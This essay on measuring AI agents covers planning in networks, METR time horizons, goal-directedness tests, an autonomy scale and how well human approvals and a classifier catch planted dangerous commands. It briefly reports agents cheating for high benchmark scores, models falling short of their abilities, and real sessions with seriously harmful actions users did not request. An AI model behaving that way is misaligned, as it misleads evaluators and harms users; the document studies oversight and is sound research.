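The network may find the right move by looking ahead and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that each layer of the same network would choose. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer chose the right move but the final output was a different one. The look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but the last layers favoured safer moves, and most of the solutions required a sacrifice. Pushing the activations away from that preference recovered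 71.7% of the lost solutions.

The evidence is stronger for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game by a model-free method. "Model-free" describes the training and leaves open what the network learns to represent. For each square of the board, a probe could read whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and in some examples the network dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving.

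They then tried to change the plan in levels designed so that the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. Adjusting the activations to favour the long path made the network take it in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer. Similar changes to a box's route worked 56% to 81% of the time, while random changes worked 4% to 34%.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains the mechanism in a network of this kind. Certain channels store future pushes, and the connections between them extend a route step by step. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it, erasing the last few steps and letting another route emerge. This closely fits the working definition of planning, because the network represents where its pushes lead and uses this to choose its moves. But the network is small and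 specialised, and a language model might work quite differently.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku's rabbit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the carrot couplet. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, though the researchers had expected it to improvise. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for the rhyme, which had activated the features for the two candidate words.

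When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model tended to write a line ending in "habit", such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected a feature for "green", it tended to end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same interventions had no effect at other positions. The planned word also influenced the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which are normally active before phrases such as "like a".

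Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." This is good evidence that the model can write towards a word represented at the line break, but weaker evidence about how often the model puts a word there itself. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their tool had no feature for some of the words.

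### A definition strict enough to fail

A few persuasive poems don't provide a rule for deciding other cases. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, proposed one. Suppose Claude has written "His hunger was" and is about to write "like". A feature active at the line break counts as a plan for "rabbit" if it passes two tests:

1. The feature encodes the later token, which means that "rabbit" is among the tokens it most strongly promotes.
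2. Suppressing the feature at that early position, and letting the model write on from there, has three effects:
   - the next token changes, so the model no longer writes "like";
   - at least one token between the next one and "rabbit" changes;
   - "rabbit" disappears from the output.

If a feature encodes "rabbit" but affects the output only immediately before the word appears, the model is improvising. The researchers draw no conclusion when suppressing the feature turns the output into nonsense, or when the later token already appears in the prompt, since the model may be attending to it there.

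They applied this definition to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. It answered the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed both tests. Some features responded to sounds such as "et", and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last word. The model seems to have found the rhyme by combining sound and theme at the end of the line.

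The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item. Python counts from zero, so the code had to refer to the second item as 1. A feature for that "1" was already active when the model was about to write a comma, eight tokens before the "1" was due. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, so it never specified the second item and failed the task.

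Of 60 programming tasks that the model solved, the method classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left 36 unclassified. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only seven of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it prepared for two different formulas at once and wrote the wrong one. Suppressing a feature for the wrong formula made it write the right one. These results suggest that instruction training improved the model's choice between plans rather than creating its ability to plan.

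The definition is clear enough for other researchers to check, but modest behaviour can count as planning under it. For example, programmers very often sort by the second item and nearly always write the code the same way. A model that has begun such a stock phrase and represents how it ends meets the definition, even if it has compared no alternatives.

### Do open models plan their rhymes?

Three studies from 2026 tested rhyming in many more models and reached different conclusions. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the Plan?*, 2026) examined 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They distinguish forward planning, in which a model represents the goal early, from backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words leading up to the goal.

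They looked for rhyme sounds, such as "-ight", and not for particular words. To steer a model from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged its activations at one position over many first lines with each rhyme, and added a multiple of the difference:

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{ing}})$$

After a first line ending in "wing", one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the first line and the final word, then had the model complete "Soaring above bathed in a golden". If the middle of the line leads up to the rhyme, the model should choose an "-ight" word more often than chance. Every model beat chance on its normal lines and did about as well on its steered ones. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is a "universal mechanism".

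This conclusion depends partly on where the steering was applied. Adding the difference at the last word of the first line worked in all the models, but adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Steering at the last word, typically in the lower layers, is close to changing the word the model read. A model that improvises would also produce the new rhyme, because it would be matching a different sound. Only the changes in the middle of the line count as evidence of planning, and some of those may come from meaning. Many "-ight" words concern light and night, so steering towards the sound may also change the subject of the line.

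Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished information that is present in a model from information that the model uses. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe one token later. They then patched in activations from a first line with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at the best layer made the second line match the other rhyme 63% of the time. In the other 13 models, this had little or no effect, whereas patching the last word of the first line usually worked.

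Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B carry information about the rhyme at the line break, but when they need the rhyme, they apparently use the last word of the first line instead. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads copy the rhyme from that word to the line break, and patching only what those heads copied still changed the rhyme 57% of the time. The percentages are rough because the patching experiments used only five pairs of first lines, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is large.

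Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models on couplets and on a simpler task. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before it writes "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and suppressing features of this kind made "an" less likely. When the middle-sized models got the article wrong, amplifying the features often corrected it, so those models seem to have had the beginnings of the same mechanism.

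In couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models planned forward, choosing a rhyme in advance, but showed little sign of planning backward, or choosing earlier words to lead up to it. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without this change, they rhymed successfully about 60% of the time. The middle of the second line often changed too, but the new words suited the new rhyme no better than the old ones did. A model steered towards the new rhyme was equally likely to complete either version of the line with it.

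| Study | What it looked for | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | A particular word at the line break that shapes the line | Claude 3.5 Haiku plans, at least in about half of the poems |
| Nainani and colleagues | A particular word whose early removal changes what follows | Gemma-2-2B improvises |
| Maar and colleagues | A rhyme sound that steering can change, and a line that makes it likelier than chance | All 23 models plan |
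| Ma and Rui | A rhyme sound that the model uses at the line break | Only Gemma-3-27B, out of 14 models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A rhyme sound that changes the ending, and a line that suits the new ending better | Qwen-3 models plan forward but hardly backward |

Much of the conflict comes from the middle column. A model can represent the need for an "-et" sound without having selected "habit". Maar and colleagues would count this as forward planning, but Nainani and colleagues would not. Maar and colleagues largely agree with Ma and Rui about the line break, but they disagree about whether an effect at the last word shows a plan.

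The disagreement over backward planning is harder to explain, because Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models. Their test is easier to pass because they removed the first line, so any trace of the rhyme in the second line would raise the score above chance. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the new line helped a model that was already being steered towards the rhyme, and that steering might hide a small benefit. Their steering was also less precise, since their rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them. The most likely explanation is that these models fit the line to the rhyme slightly, and much less than Claude 3.5 Haiku did in the published examples.

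### From a rhyme to a repair

Six words is a very short horizon for a plan. A coding agent that works on a program for a week has to choose between approaches, remember why it rejected some of them, and change course when a test fails. Writing "like a" to reach "rabbit" requires none of this. Finding the "rabbit" plan shows that a model can look ahead while predicting one token at a time, but not that it can look ahead over thousands of steps.

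*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied three open models acting as agents that moved through small grids, seeing only the neighbouring squares, or shopped on a simulated website. The agents often went in circles. In 34% to 58% of all the grid states tested, depending on the model, a probe trained to rank the possible moves picked the best one, but the agent chose a worse one. The agent chose the best move when the probe did not in less than 2% of states. On the shopping site, the corresponding figures were about 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%.

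If the probe detected the agents' own evaluation of their moves, the agents represented the better outcome but didn't act on it, like the chess network that found a winning sacrifice and played something safer. In that case, they weren't planning in the sense of choosing an action because of where it leads. But the probe may have derived some of the ranking information itself, since it was trained on the correct rankings and the agents' activations contained an accurate map from which to derive them. Adjusting the activations along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the agents' choices. A different adjustment, based on how activations naturally vary with an action's value, influenced the choices more reliably. Using the probe to decide when to apply this second adjustment raised one model's average shopping score from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1.

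Planning also involves considering options that one doesn't take. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed activations into short codes and measured how much the codes from different parts of a run had in common. Models retained information about correct continuations that they did not write, and looked further ahead when the task required it. These results are statistical associations, and the study did not use interventions to show that the models compared the options.

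Over longer stretches, models seem to depend on what they write down. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations at each point in its reasoning trace. When the model had to decide whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times, the probe did little better than guessing until the last count, when its accuracy passed 90%. On easier questions, probes could roughly predict the answer from early activations. Xu and colleagues call this planning horizon "myopic". The result shows that the model had not worked out the answer in advance, but it could still have planned the steps, just as a person can plan to count the digits without knowing the total.

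For a long repair, then, much of the plan may be in the agent's trace and notes, where researchers can test it by altering the text, the same method they use to find out whether a trace affects an answer. Failing to find a plan in the activations would be weak evidence on its own that the model had none. Nainani and colleagues' features covered only one type of component in the model, and when Lindsey and colleagues' tool found no planned word, they could not tell whether the model had not planned one or the tool had missed it. None of these studies examined a leading model of late 2026, and in the Qwen-3 family, planning was more common in larger models.

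A researcher could run a similar experiment on the coding agent. After the agent reads that the login code has moved to session.ts, the researcher would suppress the features for that file before the agent chooses its next command. If the agent had been planning to edit session.ts, it should now open something else, and its preparatory steps should change too. The experiment requires access to the model's activations, so the company that trained a closed model can run it, but a programmer who rents the model can't.

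## Why is it hard to measure one property without the others?

A programmer who can't look inside the model has to judge the coding agent mainly by whether it succeeds, and a success rate doesn't distinguish between causes of failure. If the agent works on the login page overnight and the test still fails in the morning, it may have reasoned badly and blamed the wrong line, or planned badly and changed a function that three other files use. It may also have found the right edit and then waited for someone to approve it, or the harness may have cut off the useful part of the test output.

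Success is more informative because it shows that the agent had enough of every ability the task required. But it doesn't show how much of each it required. If the error message showed the faulty line, the agent hardly had to reason. If the programmer refused two bad edits, the programmer did some of the reasoning.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known measure of AI agents, the 50% time horizon, also combines several abilities in one number. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in that person's time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

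Most of the tasks described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
2. METR connects the model to a harness, using a small set of practice tasks to choose a suitable one and fix faults.
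3. The agent attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens. Reviewers check for runs in which it got a high score by cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where $p$ is the probability of success and $t$ is the human time. A more capable model has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The probability is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. If $\alpha$ were 6 and $\beta$ were 1, with time in minutes, the horizon would be 64 minutes. That model would complete 73% of 32-minute tasks and 27% of 128-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only about 24 minutes.

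GPT-4's time horizon, the length of task it could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, was about 4 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, gave about 110 minutes for leading models such as OpenAI's o3. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

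The trend is more reliable than any single figure. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The interval is wide because the older task set had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The new set includes longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of its human completion times are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

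### What the horizon doesn't measure

METR explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a week-long horizon doesn't mean that an agent runs for a week. An agent also can't extend its horizon just by doing more work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, even if they kept the agent busy for a month. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

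The horizon also doesn't measure how freely people let an agent act. METR runs every agent without a person approving its steps, so this freedom is the same for every agent it tests. If a company requires its programmers to approve every command its coding agent runs, the agent becomes less autonomous, but the model's horizon doesn't change. The agent's code and usage records are better evidence of this kind of autonomy.

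The harness affects the result, so METR spends time choosing one. When METR (2026) moved to different evaluation software in January and enlarged its set of tasks, the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error. This suggests the choice between two well-maintained systems matters little. It doesn't show that a bad harness is harmless, because METR tries to remove a harness's faults before testing.

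It is harder to tell how much reasoning and planning each contribute. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So tasks of similar length differ in some way that strongly affects whether the model succeeds. Some may require a difficult inference and others a long sequence of dependent steps, but the horizon averages over them.

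The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the models as 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Separating effort from ability

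One way to explain a poor result is to measure each ability separately, predict how well the agent should have done, and compare the prediction with its actual performance. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues used this method to measure goal-directedness, which they define as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal.

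In the simplest task, Information Gathering, a model has three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. One measurement of an 8-centimetre block is therefore off by about 0.8 centimetres, while the average of 16 measurements is off by about 0.2 centimetres.

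The researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The score compares the model's real tower with the simulated one:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{predicted}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Here each $R$ is an average result, and $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average from choosing at random. If random choices gave 15 centimetres, we expected 17 from the model's measuring skill, and its real towers averaged 16, the score would be 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its limited skill allows.

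The other three tasks need more abilities:

- Cognitive Effort: the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible. The subtasks are thinking of arrangements, working out their heights and picking the best.
- Plan and Execute: the model also has to build the towers, one action at a time. Each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes interrupts the work.
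- Combined: the model has to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of their predicted results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they still seemed to fall somewhat short on Information Gathering and the Combined task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks.

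Many of the losses came from taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when the heights were part of a larger task than when estimating a height was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any.

This test scores a model's goal-directedness by comparing how well it builds towers as part of a larger task with how well it builds them when that is its only task. No model did the Plan and Execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built about equally well in both cases. GPT-4o scored lower because it was nearly perfect when it only had to build, but no better than the others on the whole task.

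### Is the shortfall really a lack of effort?

The prediction assumes that a model with every separate skill can combine them. Combining them may be a further skill that none of the subtasks measures. The model has to keep track of which blocks it has measured, and decide how much accuracy the tower requires and when to move on. Everitt and colleagues accept that a shortfall could reflect poor planning if a model didn't understand how the parts fitted together. They checked the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, though on three of the tasks the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

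A system can have the right approach and still fail to carry it out, just as a person can know the steps of a recipe and still be unable to manage four pans at once. The team tested one version of this explanation, that performance dropped merely because there was more text to read, and ruled it out.

Their experiment with encouragement is more useful. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on Information Gathering when they told it to "really go for it", and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement shouldn't help a model that is already doing everything it can, so a lack of effort probably caused some of the shortfall. But the encouraged model still did much worse than its separate skills predicted, and an inability to combine those skills could explain some of the remaining gap.

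In a further experiment, researchers could tell the model to measure every block 16 times before building. If its towers then matched the prediction, that would show that it could carry out the combined task and that its mistake was deciding to stop measuring early. It may still have made that decision either because it misjudged how much accuracy it needed or because it was trained to finish quickly. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to limit the length of their answers, which could compete with the goal of building the best tower.

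The method can also give a model too high a score. If the model makes little effort on the subtasks too, the researchers will underestimate its abilities. They assume that short tasks require less motivation than long ones, which is plausible but would be hard to check for a coding agent that works for days.

### Changing one condition at a time

Wilson and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by simulating an agent whose beliefs and preferences are separate components, so they can change one without changing the other. Nobody can adjust a language model this precisely, but a programmer can change the conditions in which the coding agent works.

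The three conditions that matter most here are whether the agent needs approval for each edit, whether it receives a plan or makes its own, and whether it can write a reasoning trace or has to act without one. A factorial design tests all eight combinations. The table shows invented success rates for an agent that attempts 100 bugs like the one in auth.ts under each combination.

| | Trace, own plan | Trace, supplied plan | No trace, own plan | No trace, supplied plan |
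|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 80% | 84% | 30% | 60% |
| Needs approval | 82% | 86% | 44% | 74% |

The programmer finds the average effect of each condition by comparing the four cells that have it with the four that don't. The agent's average success rate is 83% with a trace and 52% without one. Supplying a plan raises the average from 59% to 76%, and requiring approval raises it from 63.5% to 71.5%.

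The average for the supplied plan is misleading, however. The plan adds only 4 points when the agent can write a trace, but 30 when it can't. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one condition depends on another. Its size is

$$(60 - 30) - (84 - 80) = 26 \text{ points}$$

The most likely explanation is that the agent normally works out its plan in the trace. Without the trace it can't make a good plan, so it benefits from being given one. The agent must also use the trace for something besides planning, because forbidding the trace still lowers success from 84% to 60% when the agent has a plan. Some of that loss could come from the agent being unable to reason about which line is at fault.

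Approval also interacts with the trace, adding 2 points when the agent writes one and 14 when it doesn't. The agent's abilities are the same in both rows, so the extra successes come from the programmer, who refuses bad edits and has the agent try again. Anyone who compared two companies' agents without knowing that one needed approval could mistake the programmer's reasoning for the agent's.

With 100 bugs in each cell, chance could easily produce a difference of 4 points but is unlikely to produce one of 26. The choice of scale can also create an apparent interaction, because an agent that already succeeds 80% of the time can't gain another 30 points. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. Here the interaction remains when we compare odds instead of percentage points, since the supplied plan multiplies the odds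 of success by 3.5 when there is no trace and by only 1.3 when there is one.

Each condition has to change only what it is meant to test. A plan that says "change line 40" gives the system the conclusion of the reasoning as well as the order of the steps. A better plan would say "find the fault, check which other files use that function, make the edit, run all the tests". Some runs should use an automatic reviewer that approves everything, to separate the effect of pausing from the effect of the programmer's judgement.

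Forbidding the trace is the least clean of the three, because a model can still reason internally. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model's 50% horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes when it writes no reasoning. That is far shorter than a working week, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks. It is also longer than GPT-4's horizon under METR's ordinary conditions, if the figures are roughly comparable. The difference between the columns therefore measures how much writing out the reasoning adds, and the model's total reasoning may be much larger.

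### Does a test measure what its name says?

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is meant to measure. A valid test of planning should give a different result when an agent's planning changes, and the same result when only something else changes, such as its permissions. By that standard, comparing an agent's success with and without a supplied plan is a better test of planning than its overall success rate, which also depends on its permissions and other abilities.

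Nguyen and Fithian argue that how valid time horizons are depends on how closely the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI. In their data, it tracks difficulty well overall, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where the relationship is flat. The horizon is therefore a reasonable measure of how hard a software task a model can complete. It is not a valid measure of autonomy, or of the ability to do any job that takes a week.

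Several findings from November 2026 show how much the second reading overstates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a new METR task in which models designed AI evaluations. METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and no model met Epoch's standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on real work inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

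These results mainly show that the charts measure something narrow, though Naam concludes that the charts are wrong. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR warns that most jobs are messier. A model can improve quickly at such tasks but more slowly at choosing what to work on.

Smaller measures need the same care. Lassiter and Bent collected agent metrics and sorted them under environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. One navigation metric scores each successful trip as the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, scores each failure as zero, and averages the results. An agent that reaches its destination half the time, always by the shortest route, scores 0.5, and so does one that always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary. These problems need different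 repairs, but the score alone doesn't distinguish them.

Another metric in the compendium, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then averages the scores over every opportunity to use a tool. A coding agent that reads the code because it isn't allowed to run the tests could lose half a point because of its permissions rather than its dexterity. The compendium makes such measures easier to find and compare, but listing a metric under "autonomy" or "environmental interaction" doesn't make it a valid test of that property. Lassiter and Bent criticise a leading collection of agent benchmarks for measuring specific abilities, such as competitive programming, instead of the components of agency.

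### A scale of self-directed behaviour

Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, tries to measure what time horizons leave out: whether a system acts when nobody has told it to. The scale runs from 0 for a system that does nothing without direct input to 5 for one that sets and revises its own goals. It covers seven dimensions:

- cognitive autonomy;
- temporal persistence, which includes memory;
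- environmental agency, which includes the use of tools;
- social agency;
- creative agency;
- self-awareness;
- goal formation.

Each dimension gets one score for behaviour during a task and another for behaviour while idle. To reach level 4 while idle, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test. The evaluator removes every trigger, including user requests, schedules and outside events, and checks whether the system's internal state still produces any activity. A nightly backup would stop without its schedule, so it gets at most level 2.

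Presgraves scored six systems and averaged the seven dimensions:

| System | During a task | While idle |
|---|---|---|
| Airi, a companion system | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Scoring the two kinds of behaviour separately is an improvement, because Claude Code can do a lot of work during a task and almost nothing between tasks, and a single score would not show that difference. The idle score also seems largely independent of permission and task difficulty, as a measure of self-starting behaviour should be.

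The scores are weak evidence because Presgraves was the only rater and also built Airi, the system with the highest scores. He observed Airi for about eleven months but scored the other five systems mainly from public documents. He discloses all of this and describes the scale as a structured descriptive framework that has not been fully validated.

The Idle-Gap Test has a deeper problem. Airi runs on a regular timer, which looks like a trigger, but Presgraves doesn't count it as one. He argues that the timer only gives Airi time to compute, and that what Airi does comes from its internal state and can't be predicted from the timer. He acknowledges that a rater who rejected this distinction would cap the affected idle scores at level 2. The distinction seems too generous. A short script could run every hour, scramble a saved number and use the result to choose a sentence to post. Its output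 would come from its internal state and be hard to predict from the timer, but few people would call the script self-directed.

The scores for behaviour during a task confound capability with independence, the problem this section began with. A system reaches level 3 for environmental agency by choosing tools that suit the task, and level 3 for goal formation by adapting its subgoals. A more capable model would do both better without acting any more independently. None of the threshold tests directly checks whether a person has to approve the system's actions, so the coding agent could get the same score in manual mode and in auto mode.

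An independent evaluator could check the idle scores by replacing the model inside Airi with a much weaker one and leaving the timer, memory and other software alone. If the scale measures self-direction, those scores should hardly change. A large drop would suggest that Presgraves had partly measured how interesting Airi's messages were.

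## How many approvals can a person give before they stop being a check?

Making a coding agent ask before each edit improves its results only if the programmer refuses the bad edits. A programmer who approves everything without reading it just slows the agent down. The harness records an approval the same way whether or not the programmer read the edit, so a log of approvals doesn't show whether anyone was checking.

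### What makes an approval nominal

An approval is nominal if the person would have given it almost regardless of what the agent proposed. Nominal approvals can still be correct. If the coding agent asks to run the tests and the programmer approves without looking, nothing goes wrong, but the programmer would also have approved a command that deletes the project.

A reviewer's catch rate, $c$, is the share of dangerous requests they refuse, and their false-alarm rate, $f$, is the share of safe requests they refuse. If $c$ and $f$ are equal, the reviewer is as likely to approve a dangerous request as a safe one, so their approval is no evidence of safety. The further $c$ rises above $f$, the better the approval works as a check.

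The approval rate combines these two rates with the share of requests that are dangerous, $q$:

$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - qc - (1-q)f$$

Suppose that one request in a thousand is dangerous. Four imaginary reviewers would then have these approval rates:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |
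| Good but fussy | 90% | 3% | 96.9% |
| Refuses 3% of requests at random | 3% | 3% | 97.0% |

A reviewer's approval rate is a poor measure of how well they catch dangerous requests. A perfect reviewer approves almost as many requests as someone who approves everything without reading it. A fussy reviewer who stops nine out of ten dangerous requests can have nearly the same approval rate as someone who refuses at random.

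To measure the catch rate, someone has to plant dangerous requests that look real but that the harness will never carry out. Real dangerous requests are too rare to measure it, and people may never notice the ones they let through. Judging one reviewer takes a fair number of planted requests, because a person who catches 26% of dangerous requests will still approve ten in a row about one time in 20.

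People also disagree about which requests are dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, who each sorted the same 125 coding-agent actions. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one called 87, so a planted request gives a clear result only if nearly everyone would agree that it should be refused.

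### Anthropic's August 2026 study

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The company suspects that many users click through by reflex, but accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands. Attentive users would approve just as many prompts if they rarely saw one worth refusing.

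Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't accept everything the agent proposes. But a plan gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject a safe one because they prefer another approach. The difference between 3% and 39% therefore doesn't measure how carelessly they treat commands.

Anthropic also ran a test with planted requests. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew that it was an evaluation but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

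Only 143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier used in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused 6 that it allowed. The other numbers in this table follow from those:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
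| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had to get past both the classifier and a person, the two together would stop 937 + 6 = 943 commands, raising the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

A second reviewer is most useful for catching what the first one misses. The testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. They would have refused about 16 if they had spotted these as often as they spotted dangerous commands in general, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too. The combined figure is a calculation that assumes people would behave the same way alongside a classifier. They might relax because something else was checking, or pay more attention because they saw fewer prompts.

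Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat, which suggests the later commands were no harder to recognise. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

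To judge whether the late approvals were nominal, we would also need the testers' false-alarm rate, which Anthropic did not report. If it was about 3%, the share of prompts that ordinary users refuse, the testers were somewhat selective early on (17% against 3%) and hardly selective after 50 prompts (5% against 3%).

Fatigue can explain only part of the poor result, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

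### False alarms and harder cases

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it was changing its own product's default from human approval to the classifier. The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. People might well read a command more carefully if it could delete their employer's database, but the study doesn't show how much difference that would make.

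Anthropic found that among real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work, and because a model judged how harmful the actions were.

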